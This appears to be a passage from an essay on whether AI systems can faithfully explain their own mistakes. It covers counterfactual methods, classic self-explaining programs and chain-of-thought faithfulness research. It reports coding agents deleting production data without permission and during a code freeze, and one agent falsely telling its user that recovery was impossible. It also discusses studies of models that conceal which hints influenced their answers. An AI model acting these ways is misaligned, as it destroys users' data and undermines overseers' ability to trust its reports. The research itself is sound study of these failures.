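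Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each step, which takes little memory and lets them recreate the noise exactly. To test for bias, they had Llama 3, a small open-weight model, invent census records. Men and women had the same median income in these records, but when the researchers changed a fictional person's sex and kept the noise, most of the men's incomes stayed the same or fell, while most of the women's stayed the same or rose.

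If nobody saved the noise, we have to infer it from the text. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues independently developed a method for this in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024). Their algorithm samples from the noise values that could have produced the text and reruns the model with them. In the deletion example, the model chooses "delete" on 70% of possible draws under the original prompt and on 40% under the clear label, and the 40% all lie within the 70%. The actual draw was one of the 70%, so the chance that the clear label would have changed the outcome is 30/70, or about 43%. In a fresh run with the clear label, the model would ask 60% of the time. The counterfactual figure is lower because a draw that produced "delete" under the original prompt is more likely than average to produce it under the clear label too.

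But the 43% figure depends on an assumption about the sampler. A sampler that drew separate noise for every possible prompt would write "delete" and "ask" just as often as the Gumbel sampler, and nobody could tell the two apart by watching their output. Yet its draw under the original prompt would be no evidence about its draw under the clear label, so the answer would be 60%. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two models can predict the same effects for every intervention and still give different answers about counterfactuals. They chose Gumbel noise partly because it is simple and has precedents in research on human choice. Without knowing how the sampler works, an investigator could measure how often a clear label leads the agent to ask, but could not say how likely the agent would have been to ask in the session that went wrong.

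Changing just one thing in a long text is also hard. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 write a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds treasure and loses everything she loves. They then renamed her Maeve and reused the same randomness for choosing each word. The story began the same way but ended with Maeve's lost love, a sailor, back in her arms. Ravfogel and colleagues edited an older model, GPT-2 XL, to place the Louvre in Rome. In one sentence, the museum's founder also changed, from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and the founding date moved back two centuries. A small change early on leads to different words, and each of these affects the words that follow. A coding session can run to hundreds of steps, and changing one of the first might produce a session that barely resembles the original.

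Agents pose a further problem because the same token can mean different things in different situations. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a text game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. Suppose we want to know what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. Keeping the random noise from the original choice makes "2" more likely again, so the calculation turns a cautious agent into a reckless one. The paper's method instead classifies each action by its meaning, such as cautious or courageous, works out the counterfactual for that meaning, and then chooses an action that fits. In tests on a text game, short biographies and Reddit comments, this kept the meaning more consistent than the token method did. For a coding agent, the classes might be "destructive"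 and "reversible", but somebody has to choose them, and the counterfactual may depend on which classes they choose.

In all these methods, software outside the model does the calculation. When a model writes "I would have asked", it has no record of the noise, so it can at most estimate what a system like itself would probably do.

### Is it still curve fitting?

Pearl's charge of "curve fitting" has a mathematical basis. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) states that information from a lower level of his hierarchy cannot answer questions at a higher one without additional causal assumptions. A system like Charlie, which has only sales records, therefore cannot answer higher-level questions. But a language model's training text contains many causal assumptions, in sources such as physics lessons, accident reports and accounts of experiments. The mathematics doesn't rule out that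 a model could learn to use them, so we have to look at how models do on counterfactual questions.

Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Executable Counterfactuals* that many tests of counterfactual reasoning are easier than they look because they give the model all the facts and leave nothing to infer. So they wrote short programs with a hidden number. One program draws a whole number *r* between 2 and 8. If the input *x* is above 15, it returns *x* + *r* when *r* is below 5, and *r* × *x* otherwise. If *x* is 15 or less, it returns *r* − *x*. A question might ask what the program would have returned for 10, given that it returned 23 for 20. Only *r* = 3 fits the first result, so the answer is 3 − 10 = −7. In the easier, interventional version, the question states that *r* is 3.

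Leading models of the time, such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, were 25–40% less accurate on the counterfactual version than on the interventional one, and they tended to fail when inferring the hidden number. They can't have failed for lack of a causal model, because the program they were given is one. o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 are both older than the model that deleted PocketOS's database, so the size of the gap may be out of date.

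Vashishtha and colleagues then trained small models to do better. Training them to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions improved their results on familiar kinds of program but worsened them on unfamiliar ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, raised accuracy on code to between 1.5 and 2 times its earlier level, and the improvement carried over to word problems. This is evidence against the strongest reading of Pearl's criticism, that training of this kind can't get beyond association, though it comes from small models and artificial problems.

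Later work by Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), *Better Think Thrice*, reports that models with strong results on reasoning benchmarks are still brittle on counterfactual questions. *What General Intelligence Requires* concludes that by early 2026 the gap had narrowed for interventions, at least on problems like those in training, but not for counterfactuals.

Some counterfactual questions have no definite answer, and a good reasoner has to notice this. *CausalT5k* (2026), a set of test questions, allows the answer "conditional" as well as "valid" and "invalid". In this test, a firm yes or no where the right answer is "conditional" counts as replacing counterfactual reasoning with "plausible associative narration". "Would the data have survived if you had asked?" is probably conditional, since the answer depends on what Crane knew about the volume.

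WhatIfBench, from *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), is the test most like explaining a real accident. It has 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. A grading model, GPT-5.4, breaks each answer into causal steps and checks whether the text supports them. It also marks the answer against a list of requirements for that question. Of six leading models, GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.62%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11%. Wang and colleagues conclude that fluent accounts of what might have happened often hide fragile causal reasoning.

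I put limited weight on these scores. The check on causal steps measures whether the answer states each link, not whether the link is true. The grader and the top-scoring model are both from OpenAI, and a grader may give higher scores to answers written in its own family's style. The main results include no human scores for comparison, and many people would also leave gaps in an essay about a world without smartphones.

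These studies support a narrower criticism than Pearl's. Models can often work out what follows from a changed action, but they are less reliable at inferring the hidden circumstances of the original case. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) says that without this inference, a supposed counterfactual is "only conditional generation with causal language attached". The PocketOS agent may have produced its sentence this way, by continuing a transcript of a disaster with the obvious remedy. But even a weak reasoner could have got the alternative right in that case, which needed very little inference because the loss of the production data had already shown what was in the volume.

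### Could the program have done otherwise?

There is an older objection to a machine's "should have", which would apply even to a perfect causal reasoner:

1. An agent should have done something only if it could have done it.
2. A program in the same state, with the same input, always does the same thing.
3. So a program could never have done anything other than what it did.
4. So it is never true that a program should have done something else.

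The first premise is a version of "ought implies can", a principle philosophers usually trace to Kant. It is plausible because we don't tell people they should have caught a train that wasn't running.

The second premise holds for language models if the noise counts as part of the state, even though the same prompt can lead to different replies. With the original prompt and noise of 0.2 and 0.6, the agent in the example writes "delete" every time. If the noise came from a truly random physical source, the premise would fail, but the agent could have asked only in the sense that a different random draw, which nobody controls, might have led it to ask.

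The argument from determinism also applies to people. If physical causes determine everything that happens in a brain, then it is never true that someone should have acted differently. Some philosophers accept this conclusion, but anyone who rejects it for people needs a better reason than determinism to accept it for programs.

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", objected to the move from the second premise to the third. He wrote about the subject in *Free Will, Even for Robots* (2000) and *Simple Deterministic Free Will*. In his view, what an agent can do depends on its situation and not on how it will choose, so it makes sense to say "I can, but I won't". To find out whether a robot can do something, we imagine disconnecting its decision process from its outputs and ask whether some other output would have achieved it. By this test, the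 PocketOS agent could have asked, because a question typed into the session would have reached Crane. Pearl's second step treats the action in the same way, by replacing the equation for the agent's choice and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

McCarthy's second paper describes a simple kind of free will that a deterministic program can have. The program first works out which actions are open to it and what each would lead to, then picks the one it prefers. In the first stage it has to treat several actions as possible, or it would have nothing to compare. A chess program does roughly this. When it moves its knight, it could have moved its bishop instead, in the sense that the bishop move was legal and the program evaluated it, even though the code ensured that it would move the knight.

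It is less clear that a language model chooses in this way. In the example, the model gave "ask" a probability of 0.3, but that doesn't show it compared the consequences of asking and deleting. The PocketOS agent was able to ask Crane, but if it never considered asking, it didn't choose between asking and deleting. A chain of thought that set out both options would be better evidence of a choice.

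In the Quanta interview, Pearl says that evolution gave us the sensation of free will because it serves some computational function. Someone who says "you should have" is telling the listener that he could have controlled the urges that made him act as he did. Pearl predicted that the first evidence of robots having this sensation would be their talking to each other in this way, and that the next would be their playing better soccer. Shachter and Heckerman see a related use for the sensation. They suggest that people come up with alternatives naturally because they experience their will as free, but they leave open whether an AI would need the same experience.

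Pearl's first sign has lost most of its value since 2018, because language models learn "should have" from human writing and would use the phrase whether or not it helped them. The second is still a good test, because a robot that plays better after being criticized has made some use of the criticism. But even if a robot passes, Pearl's account would explain only why saying "should have" is useful. A useful sensation can be an illusion, so arguing that a "should have" statement is true still requires something like McCarthy's reply.

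The philosopher Harry Frankfurt attacked a principle close to the first premise. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), he describes a man, Jones, who decides to do something wrong. Unknown to Jones, another man, Black, wants him to do it and would have forced him if he had been about to decide otherwise. Black never has to act. Jones could not have avoided doing it, but he did it for his own reasons, and Frankfurt thinks we would still hold him responsible. Suppose, similarly, that a fault in Cursor's software would have deleted the PocketOS volume even if the agent had stopped to ask. The agent went ahead by itself, so the fault had no effect, and the deletion still looks like the agent's mistake.

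Strictly, Frankfurt is attacking the claim that responsibility requires being able to do otherwise, which is not quite a claim about "should have". But if Jones is to blame for the deed, then presumably he should not have done it, and if that is true even though he could not avoid it, the first premise is false. The example is weakest for deterministic choices, the case a program most needs it to cover. It works because Jones seems to decide freely while Black waits. If earlier causes had already fixed his decision, a sceptic would say that he was never responsible. McCarthy's reply is more useful to a program because it allows for a completely deterministic choice.

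But any agent that can send messages passes his test for whether it could have asked, even one that would never ask, whatever it read. When we say a person could have done something, we usually also mean that a good enough reason would have moved them to do it. Rerunning the session with a clear label on the volume would test both this and the agent's claim that it guessed. If the agent then asked in 95% of runs instead of 30%, it could have asked in this stronger sense too. If it still asked in only 30%, the label made no difference, and "I could have asked" would mean little more than that it might have asked by chance.

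## Self-models: what a system must represent about itself

A self-model is a system's representation of its own abilities, state or way of deciding, which it can use to predict or explain itself. Investigators can learn about the PocketOS agent by rerunning the session with a clear label on the volume, but the agent had to answer Crane from the information it already had. It needed some information about how it makes decisions to report reliably that it had guessed, and information about what it and Railway could undo to report reliably whether the deletion was irreversible.

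A system can have a good self-model in one respect and none in another. A driver may know exactly how wide her car is and have no idea that she brakes late. Four kinds matter for explaining mistakes:

| Self-model of | Question it answers | A mistake it can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Body | What parts do I have, and how do they fit together? | A robot stumbles because one leg is shorter than its controller assumed |
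| Abilities | What can I do? | An agent gives up on a repair that it could have made |
| Decision procedure | How did I get from what I knew to what I did? | A simulated pilot fires because it has wrongly classified an aircraft as hostile |
| Dispositions | What do I tend to do? | A coding agent leaves the same security hole in one program after another |

A coding agent's closest equivalent to a body is the set of tools, files and keys it acts through. The explanation "I should have asked you first" depends mostly on a model of the agent's abilities, because the agent must know that it can ask. The explanation "I guessed" depends on a model of its decision procedure, which is much harder for a language model to get, although some older programs had one with almost no extra work.

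### Programs that looked up their reasons

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, moved simulated blocks and pyramids around a table in response to typed English. To carry out a request, it set a goal, broke it into smaller goals and recorded them. If the user asked why it had moved a block, it looked up the goal behind the move and might answer that it had needed to clear the block underneath. Each further "why" took it one goal higher, until it reached the user's own request.

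MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections using several hundred if–then rules. Under one rule, an organism that is rod-shaped, gram-negative (a result of a staining test) and able to grow without oxygen is probably a bacteroides. When MYCIN prompted the doctor for a test result, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was checking. Typing HOW showed the rules it had used to reach a conclusion.

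These explanations accurately described the mechanism because both programs read them from the structures that produced their behaviour, so any rule MYCIN displayed was one it was using.

In *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, Johnson (1994) writes that explanations based on traces of rules tend to fail because they contain too much detail about the program and too little about its subject or the reasons for its design. For example, MYCIN had a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. It could cite the rule but not explain it, because its developers had left out the fact that the drug stains growing teeth.

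### Debrief, step by step

Johnson's own program, Debrief, explained the decisions of TacAir-Soar, an artificial fighter pilot in a military simulation. Human pilots have to justify their key decisions after a mission, and Johnson wanted the artificial one to do the same. In his example, the pilot is on patrol when an unknown aircraft, or bogey, appears on its radar. A surveillance plane confirms that the bogey is hostile, and the pilot closes in and destroys it with a missile. Afterwards, the user selects the line "I started using my weapons" from a summary of the mission and asks for the reason. Debrief gets its answer in five steps:

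1. *Record.* During the flight, whenever the pilot makes a decision that the designers have marked as explainable, Debrief saves the event and whatever has changed in the pilot's working memory. This memory is a set of attributes with values, such as the bogey's intention. A typical mission produces several hundred of these records, while a full trace would list more than 6,000 rule firings.
2. *Recall.* Debrief rebuilds the working memory as it stood when the pilot chose to use weapons.
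3. *Replay.* It disconnects a copy of the decision from the simulator, so that nothing really gets fired, and checks that the pilot chooses weapons again. The check can fail, because Debrief saves the memory only after the pilot has chosen, and the choice may already have altered it. In that case Debrief looks for an intermediate state, between the saved one and the one before it, in which the pilot would make the same choice.
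4. *Vary.* It deletes one attribute and runs the decision again. If the pilot now does something else, the attribute mattered. If the attribute is an object with attributes of its own, like the bogey, Debrief tests those in the same way.
5. *Report.* It lists the attributes that mattered and any action that the pilot would have taken without them.

If *D*(*s*) is the action that the pilot chooses in state *s*, and *s* − *f* is the same state without the attribute *f*, then *f* mattered if

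*D*(*s* − *f*) ≠ *D*(*s*)

Debrief ran seven of these simulations for the weapons decision, two to establish that the bogey mattered and five to find which of its attributes did. The relevant facts included that the bogey was known to be hostile, the rules of engagement allowed an attack, and the pilot had already chosen its interception path. Debrief also reported that in slightly different circumstances the pilot would have flown toward the bogey to reduce the distance. When the user asked why the pilot believed that the rules allowed an attack, Debrief answered that the pilot had identified the bogey electronically as hostile and received confirmation from the surveillance plane.

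Singh and colleagues used the same kind of comparison when they removed the surveillance material from Kimi's files, but Debrief makes it on its own system, without reading the pilot's rules. Soar, the underlying software framework, does not let a program inspect its own rules. According to Johnson, Soar's designers chose this restriction to reflect how hard people find it to introspect on their own memory. Debrief therefore has to learn about the decision procedure by experiment. Its answers still accurately describe the mechanism, because it experiments on the same procedure that flew the aircraft.

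Debrief can miss a cause that is the absence of something. If the pilot fired partly because no friendly aircraft was nearby, there may be no attribute to delete. Programmers can get around this by storing an explicit value such as "unknown", but they have to think of it in advance. The PocketOS deletion may have had such a cause, if the agent went ahead because nothing it had read marked the volume as live data.

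Like the single changes to Kimi's files, Debrief's deletions can miss causes that back each other up. If either the electronic identification or the surveillance plane's report alone would have been enough for the pilot to attack, Debrief would list neither.

Johnson tested Debrief with fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve. They found its explanations extremely helpful for checking the artificial pilot's behaviour. They often wanted to challenge the beliefs cited in the explanations, so he added questions about beliefs.

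### Diagnosing a failure of reasoning

Debrief explains good and bad decisions in the same way, without judging them. *Introspective multistrategy learning* (Cox and Ram, 1999) describes Meta-AQUA, a program that looks for faults in its own reasoning and tries to repair them. Meta-AQUA reads simple stories and explains why the characters act as they do. In one example, the only reason it knows for hitting something is to cause pain, so when a girl called Lynn hits a ball, it concludes that she wants to hurt the ball. The story then explains that she wanted to move the ball to Elvis, who was playing with her.

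Meta-AQUA keeps a trace of its reasoning, including its grounds for each decision. It compares the explanation it expected with the one in the story and classifies the failure by its symptom, which here is a contradiction. The symptom would have been an impasse if Meta-AQUA had tried to explain the hit and found no explanation, and a surprise if it should have made a prediction but had not tried to make one.

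The program then uses the symptom to look up stored patterns of failure and tries to fit them to the trace. The patterns cover gaps and errors in its knowledge, its goals, its methods of reasoning and its input. They also cover forgetting, when the right knowledge was in memory but the program failed to retrieve it. A pattern that fits comes with a list of things to learn. In Lynn's case, Meta-AQUA needs to store the new explanation for hitting and learn when to prefer it to the old one.

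Finally, a planner decides which learning algorithms to run and in what order. One algorithm might delete low-confidence memories, while another raises the confidence of some of them. If the deletion comes first, the program loses memories that the other algorithm would have strengthened. Cox and Ram found that running the algorithms in an arbitrary order could make Meta-AQUA perform worse than if it had learned nothing.

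The program can identify what it expected, which piece of knowledge failed, and what it would need to know to avoid repeating the mistake, which is close to a full causal account. *Plan Debugging in an Intentional System*, by Collins, Birnbaum and colleagues, takes a similar approach to failed plans, using an agent's model of itself to find which part of its planning or execution caused the failure.

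But Meta-AQUA can diagnose only the kinds of failure its designers anticipated. If no stored pattern fits, it cannot explain the failure. It also depends on the story to supply the right answer, and Cox and Ram had not implemented the step that checks whether a repair worked. Cox, Oates and Perlis later acknowledged that Meta-AQUA does not account for all the ways people are known to monitor their own thinking.

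### A robot that worked out its own shape

The designers of these programs supplied the structures that the explanations came from. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that had to discover the structure of its own body. It began with a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. Its software then generated 15 models of the body that might explain the result, and searched for a movement for which the models' predictions differed most. After the robot made that movement, the software dropped the models that had predicted the tilt badly and bred new ones from the rest. Bongard compared the process to natural selection in an interview with Scientific American.

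After 16 of these movements, the robot used its best model to work out how to walk. It threw its body forward, somewhat like an inchworm. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot's sensor readings no longer matched the model's predictions, so it revised the model and found a new, hobbling gait.

The robot's self-model could be used to explain a stumble but not a bad decision, and the robot could not report either in language. Its advantage over MYCIN was that it tested its self-model against the world, whereas MYCIN could display a mistaken rule indefinitely without detecting the error.

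### True accounts of faulty structures

An explanation read from a program's rules reproduces any errors in those rules. If a MYCIN rule recommended the wrong drug, WHY would give the true reason for the bad recommendation, and a doctor who saw the rule could object to it. In Crane's case, the equivalent would be having the agent's actual assumption about the volume in writing.

The explanation is less reliable if it comes from a separate description of the system. *Explanation as Question Answering based on a Task Model* (Goel, Sikka and colleagues, 2022) describes AskJill, a question-answering agent within Skillsync, a system that matches companies with colleges that can retrain their workers. AskJill answers from a model of Skillsync's design, which sets out its tasks, methods and knowledge. At the time of the paper, it could answer questions about Skillsync's tasks and vocabulary. If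 a bug made the code depart from the design, AskJill would presumably describe what Skillsync was supposed to do rather than what it did, which would mislead a user trying to understand the mistake.

*Combining Cognitive and Generative AI for Self-explanation in Interactive AI Agents* (2024) uses models of the same type for an agent called VERA and treats them as the agent's "theory of its own mind". A generative AI system helps turn these models into answers. The models give it a definite basis for its explanations, but they can still be wrong. In *Layered Disclosure*, Riley, Stone and Veloso kept the explanation closer to the mechanism by building agents whose architecture lets them reveal their internals on request.

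A language model's weights are billions of numbers, with no rule about deletions that a program could look up and display. Because nobody wrote the model's decision procedure, nobody can describe it accurately in the way that Skillsync's designers could describe theirs. The model's training text includes descriptions of language models, but mostly of earlier ones, and the instructions in its context window may include very little about the software around the model.

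### Replit and the "impossible" rollback

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs software from instructions in ordinary English. The agent deleted his production database during a code freeze, when it was not supposed to change anything without his permission. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). When Lemkin questioned the agent, it called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and said it had run unauthorized commands and panicked when its queries came back empty.

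The agent also wrongly told him that he couldn't get the data back. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), it said that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible because the agent had destroyed every version of the database. But the rollback worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start documentation listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses.

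The agent therefore had a wrong model of its abilities, or it had no such model and made up an answer. This mistake could have been worse than the deletion, because a user who believed the agent might have given up on data that was still there. The PocketOS agent made a similar mistake when it called its own deletion irreversible. Both agents were right about what they had deleted, which they could read in the transcript. They were wrong about what could be recovered, which depended on the hosting company's system. Lemkin told Fortune that with more experience he would have challenged the agent's claims instead of relying on them.

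The agent's claim that it panicked is about its decision procedure, and no published evidence supports it. The admission did not remove the cause of the error, whatever it was. On 20 July, Lemkin reported that the agent had violated another code freeze within seconds of his post saying there was no way to enforce one. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced measures that do not require the agent to represent anything about itself: an automatic separation between development and production databases, better rollbacks and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

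### The case against asking

Benj Edwards, a technology journalist, used the Replit case in *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes*, which Ars Technica published in August 2025. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. There is no lasting individual behind a chatbot's name who remembers making the mistake. Each reply is new text from a statistical model.
2. The model cannot inspect its training, the software around it or the limits of its own abilities.
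3. If someone asks for an explanation anyway, the model writes the kind of explanation that people usually write, and the wording of the question affects which one.
4. So the explanation is a poor guide to what went wrong or what the system can do.

*How to Get an AI to Lie to You*, a One Useful Thing essay from when ChatGPT could not yet search the web, had already drawn a similar conclusion. It describes asking a chatbot to rate fantasy characters' chess skill and then explain the ratings. The reasons sounded plausible, but according to the essay they had no connection with how the chatbot had produced the ratings. The essay concludes that asking such a system to explain itself guarantees a lie.

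To explain a mistake, a system needs a record of what happened or access to whatever caused it. Being a lasting individual matters less. MYCIN was not an individual with memories, but its answers about its rules were true. A coding agent usually has at least the record, in its context window.

A chatbot without that record shows what Edwards is worried about. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes a new chat that opened with a request for ChatGPT to apologize for its advice about hiring a giraffe. ChatGPT had never given such advice and had no earlier conversation to consult, so its apology depended entirely on the request.

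Edwards's claim about what models cannot inspect is well supported for the software around them, as the Replit rollback shows. But a company can put its documentation in the context window, and an agent can then look up what a rollback covers without inspecting itself. The claim is also partly right about models' abilities. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes 2025 research in which chatbots often judged their own performance poorly, though Oppenheimer, one of the researchers, thought they might do better after thousands or millions of trials.

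The conclusion follows from the third premise only if the true cause has no influence on what the model writes. A familiar explanation can still be the right one, since people often guess because they are in a hurry and often regret not having asked. Testing whether a model's states during a single reply influence its explanation requires experiments on its activations. Lasting dispositions are easier to test because researchers can train one into a model and see whether the model reports it.

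### Dispositions that nobody described to the model

Jan Betley and colleagues carried out this test in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour that never included a description of it. They trained one model on choices between gambles and safer options, in which the answer was always the riskier one. When asked afterwards about its attitude to risk, the model described itself as risk-seeking. Another model, trained to write insecure code, reported that its code was insecure.

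Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, 2025) repeated the experiments on smaller, open models and looked for the mechanism. They added a third behaviour, also from Betley's work, in which the model tries to get someone to say a particular word without using it or revealing the game. The models' answers to questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" matched their training in 100% of cases for risk, 85% for insecure code, and 66% and 56% for the two secret words, "ring" and "spring".

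These figures come from very small changes to the models. Normally, a layer of the network multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of weights *W*. Bozoukov and colleagues left *W* alone and trained only a row of numbers *A* and a column *B* in a single layer, so that the output became

*h* = *Wx* + α*B*(*Ax*)

Here *Ax* is a single number and α is a fixed scale, so the training can only shift the activations along one direction, *B*, by an amount that depends on *x*. Bozoukov and colleagues then replaced this with a shift that was the same for every input, and the models described themselves correctly about as often as before.

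This counts against a strict version of Edwards's argument, because the models were reporting something about their training that no text had told them. But it also suggests a less impressive explanation than self-examination. Training that pushes a model toward risk might make it choose risky options and also make it more likely to use the word "risk" when it describes itself. Both effects would then come from the training, without the model consulting its own behaviour. One way to check is to ask the same model about a stranger's attitude to risk. If it calls the stranger risk-seeking too, its answer about itself is much weaker evidence of self-examination.

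The questions were also fairly easy. Many called for a one-word answer, and one included the fact that the model had been fine-tuned to choose between lotteries in a particular way, so the model only had to say which way. The percentages come from the best layer for each behaviour, so a layer chosen at random would probably do worse.

Bozoukov and colleagues found no general capacity for self-knowledge behind the models' reports. The directions for risk and insecure code were almost unrelated, and steering a model with a vector taken from one behaviour produced correct self-descriptions of the other in only 10–22% of answers. They suggest that the models may be adopting separate "self-aware personas" for different contexts.

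*Looking Inward* (2024), by Felix Binder and colleagues, provides better evidence that a model's self-reports can follow its own behaviour. The researchers trained models to predict what they would do in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model trained on the same data about that behaviour, which suggests that the first model used information that was not in the data. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions changed too. The method worked on simple tasks but failed on more complex ones.

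Even an accurate report of a disposition may not explain a particular mistake. Suppose that a model left security holes in 10% of its programs before fine-tuning and in 80% afterwards, and that the fine-tuning never prevented a hole that would otherwise have been there. The share of later holes that are due to the fine-tuning is then

(0.80 − 0.10) / 0.80 ≈ 88%

so "I tend to write insecure code" is probably the right explanation for any one of them. If the fine-tuning had raised the rate only from 10% to 13%, the share would be about 23%. The model might describe its new tendency just as accurately, but about three-quarters of the holes would have been there without it.

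## Plausible and faithful explanations of an error

An explanation is plausible if a listener finds it convincing, whether or not it is true. It is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the action. The PocketOS agent's statement was plausible enough for Crane to cite it as evidence against Cursor. Its claim to have guessed was faithful only if such a guess helped produce the command.

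An explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose a loan-screening program rejects a man's application and gives his low income as the reason, when it has actually been rejecting every application that arrives as a scanned image. Its explanation is plausible but unfaithful. If it had given the scan as the reason, the explanation would have been faithful, but the applicant might well not have believed it. This is a particular problem with machine errors, because they can have causes that would never influence a person.

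### How a model added 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They looked for features, which are patterns in the model's activations that respond to something specific, such as a number ending in 9. They then worked out which features influenced which others as the model computed the answer.

For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the answer, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path handled only the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leading to a sum ending in 5. The model combined the two results and answered 95.

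When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This method, which children learn at school, correctly gives 95, but the researchers found the same two paths as before in the model's computation and no carrying. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its ability to add came from a separate process that no text describes.

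The false explanation did no harm here because the answer was right. But suppose Haiku had answered 85 and explained, "I forgot to carry the 1." This would convince a teacher, since a pupil who forgets to carry gets 85. Haiku apparently has no carrying step, however, so a user who told it to carry more carefully would not be addressing the cause of the error. A more likely cause would be a low estimate on the first path. If that estimate were 88, for example, Haiku would answer 85 because it is the closest number ending in 5.

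The researchers warn that their method gives only a partial picture and that they chose examples where it worked. They also found a case in which Haiku's written reasoning was faithful. When asked for the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was using the square root of 64, and the features showed that it was.

Haiku behaved differently on a harder problem, which required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. Haiku can't compute that cosine, but the user had suggested that the final answer was 4. Haiku worked backwards from 4 to get 0.8 for the cosine, then presented this as a step toward the answer. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's written steps changed to match.

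### Planted hints

Researchers can run a similar test without looking inside the model, by planting a cause and checking whether the model reports it:

1. They give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. They count how many of the chains of thought in those cases acknowledge the hint.

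The result is an acknowledgement rate:

acknowledgement rate = (switches in which the model acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment of this kind by Yanda Chen and colleagues as the most comprehensive up to that point. Chen's team used six kinds of hint, including appeals to agree with someone, answers hidden in the question's metadata and information the model was not supposed to have. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so readers could not treat length as a sign of honesty.

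Young then tried the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. Chen's low figures were therefore not typical of all reasoning models. However, the overall rate differed by up to 12.9 percentage points between three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases.

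A keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. It seems at least as likely that the acknowledgement is missing because answers are shorter than the thinking and leave most of it out. Either way, someone who sees only the answer learns much less about the cause, and Crane's post included only the agent's answer.

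It is also unclear how much is wrong with a chain of thought that leaves out the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that it can still be faithful. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes several ways a hint might work: it might lead the model to accept reasoning it would otherwise have recognized as bad, slightly bias many steps, or affect only one stage, such as how the model first frames the question. To tell these apart, researchers can rerun the model from different points in its reasoning and see where the answer shifts.

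If the hint only changed which evidence the model considered, the chain of thought could accurately report how that evidence led to the answer. But it would leave out the hint, so someone investigating a mistake would miss the cause they needed to remove.

One result suggests that models may disclose harmful influences more often than helpful ones. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, which Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave the same way, their explanations of mistakes could be more faithful than their explanations of successes.

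### Predicting a model from its explanations

Tests that use planted hints only work on models that are misled by them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that such tests will become less informative as models improve. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company says it had no viable evaluation dedicated to faithful reasoning.

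Their alternative starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, a model reads a patient's description, decides whether he has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, sees the patient and the decision but not the explanation. It then has to predict what the first model will decide about another patient, who differs in one or two respects, such as age. Afterwards it makes the same prediction with the explanation in front of it. If *A*₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and *A*₁ its accuracy with them, then

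gain = *A*₁ − *A*₀

normalised gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

The denominator, 1 − *A*₀, is the share of predictions that were wrong without explanations, so the normalised gain is the net fraction of those errors that the explanations remove. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the normalised gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. A normalised gain of 1 would mean that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative value would mean that they made predictions less accurate.

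Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics. Averaged over five predictors, every model's explanations helped, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points. The normalised gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. Explanations helped most in diagnosing diabetes (42.8%) and least in moral dilemmas (6.0%).

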